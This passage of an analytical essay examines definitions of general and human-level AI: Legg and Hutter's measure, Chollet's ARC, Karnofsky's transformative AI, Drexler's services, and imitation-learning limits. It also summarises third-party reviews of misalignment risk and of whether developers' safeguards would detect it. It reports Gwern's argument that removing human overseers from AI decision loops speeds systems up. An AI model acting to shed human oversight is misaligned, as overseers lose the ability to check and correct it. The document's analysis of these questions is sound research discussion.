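LeCun had already stated the conclusion more bluntly in December 2025 on Shwartz-Ziv and Roush's podcast, *The Information Bottleneck*. He called general intelligence "complete BS" and said our impression that we have it is an illusion. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports Hassabis's reply that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

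Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it is learning. He calls a system "general" if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains and the large AI models are both approximately general in this sense. He finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk sided with him.

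Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. For example, a rule that gives a yes or a no for every combination of forty yes-or-no facts covers 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. Most such rules have no pattern, so a person could learn one only by memorising every answer, which would take about 35,000 years at one answer per second. The same limits of time and memory count against Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything.

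Much of this dispute is about whether the word "general" fits human intelligence. Both sides agree that people can't learn most possible rules, that they can learn an impressive number of useful ones, and that computers play better chess than Carlsen. Hassabis seems to me to be following ordinary usage in calling human intelligence general, since we also call a public library general even though it holds almost none of the books that could be written.

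Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are quibbling over words. They reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, since researchers who think people are general may aim to imitate people and miss valuable things that people cannot do. This worry is sensible, but it concerns research priorities, and someone who calls people general could share it.

Two disagreements would remain even if the terms changed. One, which researchers can test, is whether a single broad system or a collection of specialized systems will do better, for the same money, at the tasks people want done. The other is how many valuable tasks humans cannot do at all. If there are many, a machine that only matched humans at everything they can do would leave most of the value unrealized.

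LeCun also called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". The claim that people are specialists doesn't support that view, though he may have other good reasons for it. If human intelligence is only a particular bundle of skills, a machine can equal it by acquiring those skills, which should be easier than becoming general.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Universal intelligence has an exact definition, and it makes no mention of people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to define a quantity that would apply equally to humans, dogs, flies and chatbots. They started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

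*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, the person or machine whose intelligence *Υ* (the Greek letter upsilon) measures.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent sends back actions. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
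- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Legg and Hutter weight the environments because an infinite number of them cannot all count equally, and because they think that intelligence involves preferring simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. The data don't rule out 58, but a test-setter would mark it wrong. The weights are also Legg and Hutter's reply to No Free Lunch, which requires all possibilities to be equally likely.

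Suppose the measure covered only three environments: two simple games of 3 bits each, and chess, at 10 bits (real chess would need far more). A chess computer that earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores 2<sup>−10</sup>, about 0.001. A crude learner that earns half the reward in each simple game and nothing at chess scores 0.125, over a hundred times as much. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a simple learner for this reason. They are unsure where people would rank, but suggest that a person's score might not be so high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain deals specifically with information from human senses.

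Nobody can calculate the score, however. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that describes something, you would have to know what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can identify which. The length of any program you find is therefore an upper limit on the complexity, but you can't in general be sure that no shorter program exists. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists the fact that the score can't be computed as one of the definition's two major limitations.

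This does not trouble Legg and Hutter, because a definition is not a test and a good definition may be impossible to apply exactly. They suggest approximating theirs with a large random sample of environments. José Hernández-Orallo had already devised a related test, the C-Test, which replaces *K* with a version of complexity that is computable because it also counts running time. Its questions look like those in an IQ test. The series *a, d, g, j* continues with *m* and has a complexity of 9, while *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* continues with *g* and has a complexity of 12. Each question's difficulty is calculated, not based on how many people got it wrong, although the test still assumes knowledge of the alphabet.

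Another complaint is that the score depends so heavily on simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score comes almost entirely from the rest. An environment of 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup>. Running a hospital surely takes more than 100 bits to describe, so being good at it adds almost nothing to an agent's universal intelligence.

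### How the reference machine can reorder agents

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's definition needs a reference machine, an agreed universal computer whose programs are measured. The choice of machine has a limited effect on complexity. A program for one machine will run on another if we put a translator in front of it, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length. But the definition's weights halve with each extra bit of complexity, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

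Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Suppose an agent receives full reward forever if its first action is to go left, and nothing forever if it goes right. There is a reference machine on which this environment has 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Every agent that starts by going left then scores above 0.999, however badly it acts afterwards, and every agent that starts by going right scores below 0.001. Another machine gives the same weight to the environment that rewards going right instead, which reverses the order.

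The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that Hutter had designed. Leike and Hutter prove that changing the reference machine can bring AIXI's score as close to the minimum as one likes. They also prove that any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. They call the measure, which Hutter helped invent, "entirely subjective".

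Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if everyone used simple machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, since those machines have very short programs for very peculiar environments. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One attempt to do so compared how easily universal machines can simulate each other, in the hope that a few would stand out, but it failed. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. In practice, researchers would probably reject the machine that favours doing nothing, but they would do so because they already think doing nothing is unintelligent.

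### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition, as part of a broader critique of existing definitions of AGI. They sort these definitions by whether a system must be able to do tasks from the start or learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. They say a good definition must describe something possible, be truly general if it claims to be, and give researchers a way to measure progress.

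| Definition | What Goldfeder and colleagues find wrong |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Impossible with finite resources |
| Morris and colleagues: broad range, human performance or better | Impossible with finite resources |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult | Not general, because people aren't |
| Hassabis: almost any cognitive task that people can do | Not general, and omits physical tasks |
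| OpenAI: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Cannot be measured, because the tasks keep multiplying |

Some of these verdicts are harsh. Morris and colleagues ask for a "wide range" of tasks, not an infinite one, so finite resources hardly rule out their definition. The complaint that a human-based definition isn't general would no longer apply if its supporters renamed their goal "human-level AI".

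Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI system can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. It needn't do all of this at once. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new. They think the most promising route combines self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting some parts from others, with an internal model of how the world responds to actions, but they require neither. They also doubt that one system should do everything, and would use different machines for folding proteins and folding laundry, for example.

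The goal is reasonable, and "how fast can it learn?" is a better question than "is it general?" But the definition still depends on people, because a system has to beat them at *any* task they can do. This makes human performance a minimum, and a more demanding one than in most definitions of AGI. Measurement also remains a problem, because nobody can check how well a system adapts to every human task, just as nobody can check its performance on all of them. For tasks outside the human range, the assessment depends on which tasks are useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined utility and leave the choice to others.

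Another weakness of speed as a measure is that a system learns fastest what it almost knows already. A program that comes with a complete book of chess openings will seem to learn openings almost instantly.

### Chollet's measure and its human reference

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Suppose two people reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 2,000. The first learned more efficiently, unless she already played a similar game. A fair measure must therefore account for priors (the knowledge built into the learner), experience, and generalisation difficulty (how far the new task differs from anything the learner has prepared for).

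In Chollet's view, skill by itself counts for little, because developers can reach almost any level of it at a particular task with enough data or hand-built knowledge, as they did in chess. Legg and Hutter object to taking computing power into account when measuring intelligence. They point out that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. That objection doesn't address Chollet's definition, which takes account of knowledge and experience. Legg and Hutter's own measure also favours agents that learn quickly from few observations.

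Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to hold starting knowledge constant. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every task is meant to be new, and the test assumes only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which people have from birth or acquire very early and which includes a grasp of objects, simple geometry and number.

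Chollet keeps people as the reference because comparing the efficiency of two learners is fair only if they begin with much the same knowledge, and human priors are the ones we know something about. He therefore wants general AI to start from similar priors and to be benchmarked against human intelligence. He says that human intelligence is itself general only in a limited sense. He also hoped to draw researchers away from trying to surpass humans at tests of skill.

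Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they reject the human benchmark. They argue that systems that improve by playing against themselves can surpass people without imitating them. They also argue, correctly, that a benchmark based on people will mostly contain problems that suit people. But dropping the benchmark leaves them without Chollet's control for prior knowledge.

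That control is hard to apply to today's models. A language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. If we count that text as experience, the model looks like a very inefficient learner, even if it needs few examples to solve a given puzzle. If we count it as prior knowledge, the model and the person no longer have the same priors, which the comparison requires. ARC avoids this problem by using puzzles unlike anything in the training data, but that works only until developers train models on similar puzzles.

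*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, so accuracy alone misses large differences between systems. But efficiency here means running cost, and a system that is cheaper to run hasn't necessarily learned from less data. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, that a test built from one family of puzzles may measure only a talent for those puzzles. This doubt also applies to ARC's human solvers, though less strongly, because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others.

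### Whether any measure avoids choosing the tasks

Each of these measures depends on someone's choice of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues publish their list, Chollet has to specify a scope, and Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to usefulness. Legg and Hutter include every computable task, but the choice of reference machine determines which of them matter.

We can compare agents without choosing weights if we call one agent better than another only when it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, as the machine that scored 9, 8 and 6 did. Leike and Hutter prove that this is useless if "every environment" means every computable one, because no agent is then better than any other. If two agents behave differently, there is some point at which they choose different actions. Some computable environment leads them to that point, then rewards an agent forever if it chooses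 the first agent's action and never if it chooses the second's. Another computable environment does the reverse, so neither agent does at least as well as the other in every environment.

So Kelly and Goldfeder et al. are right in one sense, because across all possible tasks nothing is above or below the human level. But by the same reasoning, a person is not above an agent that does nothing, since some environment rewards doing nothing. Most people would see this as a reason to exclude such environments. A machine could then beat people at every remaining task, in which case the weights given to the tasks would no longer matter.

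## The case that machines matter before they match people

One way to choose which tasks matter is by their consequences. Someone who cares about employment, scientific progress or public safety can ask how machines affect it without deciding whether they match people overall. LeCun and his co-authors argue that a system can be extremely useful without being general. The stronger position here is that machines could transform the whole of society and still fall short of people in many ways.

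### Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky (2016) called AI transformative if it brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This bar is higher than it sounds, and Open Philanthropy later found that most people misunderstood the definition, perhaps because it resembles the "fourth industrial revolution" that so many writers predict. By 2019 AI had begun to change how companies worked and had made widespread surveillance possible for anyone with enough money. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) judges that these effects fell far short of the definition. The paper adds that whether surveillance permanently changes authoritarian governments' ability to suppress dissent depends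 more on politics than on technology.

Karnofsky also gave a more detailed version, under which AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change.
- It can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
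- It is part of a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a change.

The conditions about scientists and jobs still compare machines with people, but Karnofsky dropped the requirement that a system match people at everything. He wanted to include AI whose impact comes from a few fields in which it is better than people, even if it lacks many human abilities.

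If AGI would transform society, transformative AI cannot arrive later than AGI, and it may arrive earlier by another route. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years, partly because of the number of possible routes to it. But AGI might not transform society if it is too expensive to use widely, and Karnofsky says only that it would probably qualify as transformative AI.

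A definition based on effects is also hard to use in practice, because nobody can test a new system for an effect it has not yet had. Historians recognised the industrial revolution once it was well under way. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to look instead for the abilities that would produce the effect.

### A process that automates science

Karnofsky considers research the most important ability. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or a collection. Developers might train some systems to write papers and others to criticise designs, then train more to judge the results or manage the rest. Karnofsky expects companies to build systems for their own purposes,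 without anyone planning the whole, until a set of them can do everything in research that used to require a person.

From then on, research could sustain its own growth, because some new ideas would make it cheaper to build and run more AI systems, which would have more ideas. Computers already contribute to research, but people still have to do part of the work, and their number grows slowly. PASTA would remove that limit even if it were only as good as human researchers, because a company can copy software.

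Karnofsky concludes that this century could be the most important in history even without AGI. A system could automate research and still be very bad at comforting a friend or folding laundry. But his definition requires the system to automate "essentially all" of research, which is close to matching people in that one field. The definition also doesn't specify how much faster research would go, although his more dramatic predictions depend on a very large speed-up.

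### Why there may be no day of parity

Some writers on AI safety would go further and stop using the phrase "human-level intelligence". They argue that it combines several thresholds that machines could reach at different times, such as being able to speed up research, disrupt the economy or take power from people, and having a claim to moral consideration.

Suppose a task needs five skills and a machine improves at each at a different rate. The machine can do the task only when the weakest of those five skills is good enough, and by then it may have been far better than people at the other four for years. It may also still be worse than most people at skills the task doesn't require. So there is no single day on which the machine as a whole reaches the human level, and the effects of automating the task begin on a date that has little to do with the machine's average ability.

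Machines can also do without skills that seem necessary. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably judged positions less well than their opponents, but made up for it by searching far more moves. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that plays better than any professional, by slowly surrounding a group of its stones. A human player would have noticed this plan, and most players would have said that nobody could beat professionals without noticing such things. A list of human abilities that machines lack is therefore reassuring only if the feared effect depends on those abilities. A research system with poor judgement about which experiment to run might compensate by running many, at least where experiments are cheap.

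Matching human ability is also not always enough to transform a field. One machine with the ability of an ordinary researcher adds about as much as one more human researcher. If machine researchers transform science, it will be because they are cheap, fast, easy to copy or more knowledgeable than any one person, and a comparison of ability leaves out all of these.

The phrase "human level" is easy to remember, whereas a minister who hears a list of eight separate thresholds may remember none of them. That is a fair reason to use it as a label for something distant, but it is a poor guide to a period when the same model is better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

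### Narrow systems with large effects

Narrow systems give the clearest evidence that a machine's effects do not depend on general ability. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding it by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that in a blind contest the program's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Biologists had found the structures of about 100,000 different proteins by then, and in 2022 Google DeepMind and its partners released more than 200 million predictions. Only about a third of those counted as highly accurate, and developing a drug from a predicted structure still takes much more work. AlphaFold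 cannot hold a conversation, but it changed how biologists work, and its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The human level at this task is hard to define, because nobody can work out a protein's shape just by reading the sequence of molecules in its chain.

Automated trading had a large effect with far less ability. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, describes how an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Futures are agreements to buy or sell at a later date, and these tracked the main American share index. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and began trading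 them with one another, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A five-second pause in trading at the exchange was enough to stop the fall. By then the panic had spread to individual shares, and over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of moments before.

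Most people would hesitate to call the selling program intelligent. A junior trader with the same order would probably have slowed down when the price collapsed. The damage came from inhuman speed combined with judgement far worse than a person's, so waiting for machines to match people would have been the wrong way to anticipate it. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) conclude in *The Flash Crash* that the high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

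The effects of social media ranking are harder to establish, because people who see different feeds also differ in other ways. Experiments avoid this by assigning feeds at random. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point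 scale, which the researchers compare to three years of change in the United States.

Ranking clearly affects what people read and for how long, and under some conditions how they feel about opponents. The experiments can't measure the effect on a whole society, because changing one person's feed leaves everyone else's unchanged. Matching a human editor isn't a useful test of the ranking program, since no staff of editors could arrange a separate page for each of several billion people.

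None of these systems comes close to meeting Karnofsky's threshold. They show that narrow machines can have large effects, but not that such machines could transform society.

### Tools, services and agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that a collection of narrow systems could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any one of them resembling a person. He reasons that people value AI for services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. Meeting new demands does require a general ability to develop new services, but that work is itself a set of tasks, such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design, testing it and monitoring it in use. AI can take these over one at a time. Drexler calls the resulting collection comprehensive AI services.

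Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system could benefit from knowing more history and chemistry than any human, yet use that knowledge only to translate. It also doesn't need to contain the machinery that trained it. Keeping development apart from use lets engineers test each part separately or have one system check another. Drexler therefore says that "AGI agents offer no compelling value". But he concedes that AGI will probably appear unless someone actively prevents it, because so many people want to build it, and that advanced AI services would make it easier to build.

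Karnofsky had made a related distinction between tools and agents in the early 2010s. A tool calculates which action would best achieve an aim and displays the answer, while an agent also takes the action. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought that AGI would probably be a tool too, and that this would make it much safer.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues, partly on economic grounds, that people mostly want results rather than advice, and that having a person approve each step slows everything down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, the system can never go more than twice as fast while that person stays. As the machine improves, the human accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so there is more to gain by removing them.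 In chess contests where people teamed up with programs, the people at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think. He adds that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act. As he notes, this holds only if the agent has learned when acting is a bad idea. The history of language models partly supports the case for tools, since the models learned most of their general knowledge by predicting fixed text rather than by acting. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to turn them into agents.

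A simple calculation shows how a general system can win even if specialised tools beat it at every step. Suppose a job has ten steps. A specialised tool does each step in one minute, but between steps a person needs five minutes to read the result and give it to the next tool. With nine such handovers, the job takes

10 × 1 + 9 × 5 = 55 minutes.

A general system that needs two minutes for each step, twice as long as the tools, finishes ten steps in 20 minutes. But if it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and nobody checks its work, it gets all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). A second attempt would bring the total time to 40 minutes and the chance of success to about 84 per cent, if the failures are independent and somebody can easily tell whether an attempt has worked. Programmers can often tell by running tests, but it is often harder to tell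 whether a medical treatment has worked.

Drexler's answer is to count coordination as another service. A coordinating system could take a request, assign the parts to specialist systems and check the results, with no person in between. For a customer, this would be much like dealing with a general agent. Drexler himself remarks that the "comprehensive" in his name for the services is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI. The remaining dispute is about how the system is organised inside, which may matter a great deal for safety but matters less for whether machines reach the human level. If Drexler is right, a collection of systems could surpass people at most work even though no single system in it does, and testing each system separately would not reveal this.

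### What general systems have changed so far

General systems with uneven abilities have already changed some kinds of work, and programming is the best example. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match the extra releases.

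The effect on jobs is less certain. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a study by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-research group, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. If AI is responsible, unemployment figures could easily fail to show it, because the people affected would include graduates who never get a first job rather than workers who lose one.

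There are several reasons for caution. The 1.5 million is the distance from a projected line, and the actual fall is less than half as large. American interest rates also rose steeply from March 2022, and many firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. A chart in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) shows that openings across the whole economy peaked in March 2022, at 7.5 per cent. ChatGPT came out eight months later, so AI can hardly have started the decline.

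The latest figures also suggest the opposite. The rate of openings rose to 4.6 per cent in October 2026, its highest since May 2024, led by finance and professional services, which many people consider vulnerable to AI. The hiring rate, however, held steady. According to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026), professional and business services accounted for about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs that the economy added that month. That is under 5 per cent of the supposed gap, and one good month is not a trend. Even a lasting recovery would not show that AI had no effect, because AI could reduce hiring at first and increase it later, once firms found more for their staff to do with it. A better test would compare similar occupations, or similar firms, that differ mainly in how much they use AI.

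Even if AI caused the whole gap, 1.5 million jobs would be about 1 per cent of American employment. That is serious for the people concerned, but small compared with the movement of most workers out of farming.

### The last tenth

The strongest objection to watching effects and ignoring parity is that the tasks machines can't do hold back the rest. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and machines take over nine hours of it and do that part instantly. The job still takes one hour. It goes ten times faster at most, and further progress at the other nine-tenths changes nothing. The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If machines take over a share *p* of the time and work *s* times faster than people, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

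1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

| Share of the job that machines take over | Speed-up if machines work instantly | Speed-up if machines work ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

If machines do their share of a job instantly, automating 90 per cent of the work makes the job ten times faster, and going from 90 to 99 per cent makes it ten times faster again. So near-complete parity does matter, at least for that job.

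The programming figures fit this pattern. If writing code became 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180 per cent) and releases became 1.3 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that writing code had been about 36 per cent of the work of releasing software, a share that would surprise few programmers. The rest would be jobs such as reviewing code and deciding what to build. This is only an illustration, because 180 per cent was the top of the range and more coding activity isn't quite the same as faster coding.

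Even if the objection holds, a tenfold increase in output would be enormous. Output per person in Britain took roughly two centuries after 1800 to rise by that much. If machines did 90 per cent of nearly every job, society would be transformed, even though those jobs would still need people. A firm could also keep its output the same with a tenth of the staff, so most workers in an occupation could lose their jobs before machines match people.

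However, the tenfold figure holds only if machines are useful almost everywhere. Suppose that half of all work goes ten times faster, that machines can't help with the other half, and that people want the products of both in fixed proportions. Making the same products then takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 times as long, so the economy speeds up by a factor of only about 1.8. The gain would be larger if people bought more of the products that became cheaper. A machine with very uneven abilities could therefore have a dramatic effect on some occupations but a modest one on the economy.

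The objection is most serious for Karnofsky's loop. If people still have to do a tenth of the research, science can speed up at most tenfold, because beyond that point adding machines doesn't help without adding people. For progress to keep accelerating, machines have to do every step, so a single missing research skill could prevent explosive progress. Even so, machines would only have to cover all of research, not match people in general, and developers may be able to remove a step instead of automating it.

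Some delays have nothing to do with whether machines reach the human level. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, whoever runs it. Machines that fully matched people would not shorten that trial, and neither would superintelligence, unless it found a reliable way to learn the result sooner.

Conversely, when people can do nine steps out of ten and are stuck on the tenth, a machine that does only the tenth makes the whole job possible. AlphaFold mattered so much because many biologists could do every other part of their work but lacked a protein's structure. A machine that supplied one missing piece of knowledge would likewise make a biological weapon possible for someone who already had the materials and the will to build it. The weapon would be just as dangerous if we counted what people do with machines as human ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor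 do.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

AI companies' safety rules mostly work on this principle. They set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities and do not wait for a model to match people in general. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, for example, set its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry at a model that gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. The relevant comparison is between a novice with the model and a novice without it. A model could therefore cross the threshold while being much worse than a professional biologist. It could also know a great deal of biology and stay below the threshold because it adds nothing to what a search engine provides.

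Even here, people are still a useful unit of measurement. In the same document, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for AI research at a model whose effect equals giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This threshold is a human level, but it covers only one job in one field.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* similarly has separate thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. It also examines misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic explained its reasoning more formally for misalignment than for research and weapons. Even when a company chooses the right field, it still has to decide where to set the threshold, and that threshold can be vague.

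It is hard to tell when a model crosses the threshold for automating research. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. These weaknesses in judgement matter because a research project can fail through one bad decision about what to measure. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably" automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, which would again leave the last tenth undone.

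By November, assessments were less reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for research. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it.

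The level of a model's ability seems to matter as well as its type. In the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

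If the models' limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk can rise as they improve, even if nothing else about them changes. We can see this problem without knowing when a model will match people overall, but someone has to know how capable it is at the things that could cause a catastrophe. METR's tests in June had already failed to find an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, because too few of the tasks were hard enough.

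## Whether learning from people limits a machine to human performance

Learning from people might seem to limit what models such as Mythos 5 can achieve. Developers first train language models to reproduce what people did or wrote, which is called imitation learning. This training rewards a model for matching people, so once the match is exact, there is nothing left to reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects this argument, summed it up in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023): "that process can't make them get any smarter than the text they're imitating". If the argument is right, human performance is a ceiling for any machine that learns only by imitation, even if much better minds are physically possible.

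### What a perfect copy would do

During training, a language model gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. The training program then adjusts the model to make the word that actually came next more likely. The penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual word.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who write "The capital of Australia is" continue correctly with "Canberra" and 30 per cent continue with "Sydney". A model that gives Canberra a probability of *p* has an average penalty of

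−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*).

The penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives Canberra a probability *p* of 0.7. A model that gave Canberra 99 per cent would be right more often, but its penalty would be 1.39. The training therefore favours a model that makes the mistake exactly as often as people do.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this. They imagine a group of experts, each equally likely to have answered any question, and a model that copies their mixture of answers perfectly. The model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. If three experts are right 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the time, the model is right 70 per cent of the time.

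Real writers mostly keep to subjects they know, so a model can learn each subject from people who know it well. Suppose a doctor answers 90 per cent of medical questions correctly and 50 per cent of legal ones, and a lawyer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 70 per cent. A model that learned medicine from the doctor and law from the lawyer would score 90 per cent, beating both overall though it would be no better than the doctor at medicine. Imitation alone can therefore produce a machine with more breadth than any person. The remaining question is whether it can produce one that beats the best people in their own fields.

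### How pooling removes mistakes

One way for a copy to improve on its sources is to pool their answers, because independent errors partly cancel. Take three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time and who err independently. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.6<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.6<sup>2</sup> × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98 per cent.

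A language model can take a similar vote by itself, since its probabilities reflect how many writers gave each answer. Developers use a setting called temperature to control how strongly the model favours the most common answer. In effect, the program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, Canberra's 70 per cent becomes 84 per cent, and at 0.1 it becomes more than 99.9 per cent. Near zero, the model almost always gives the most common answer.

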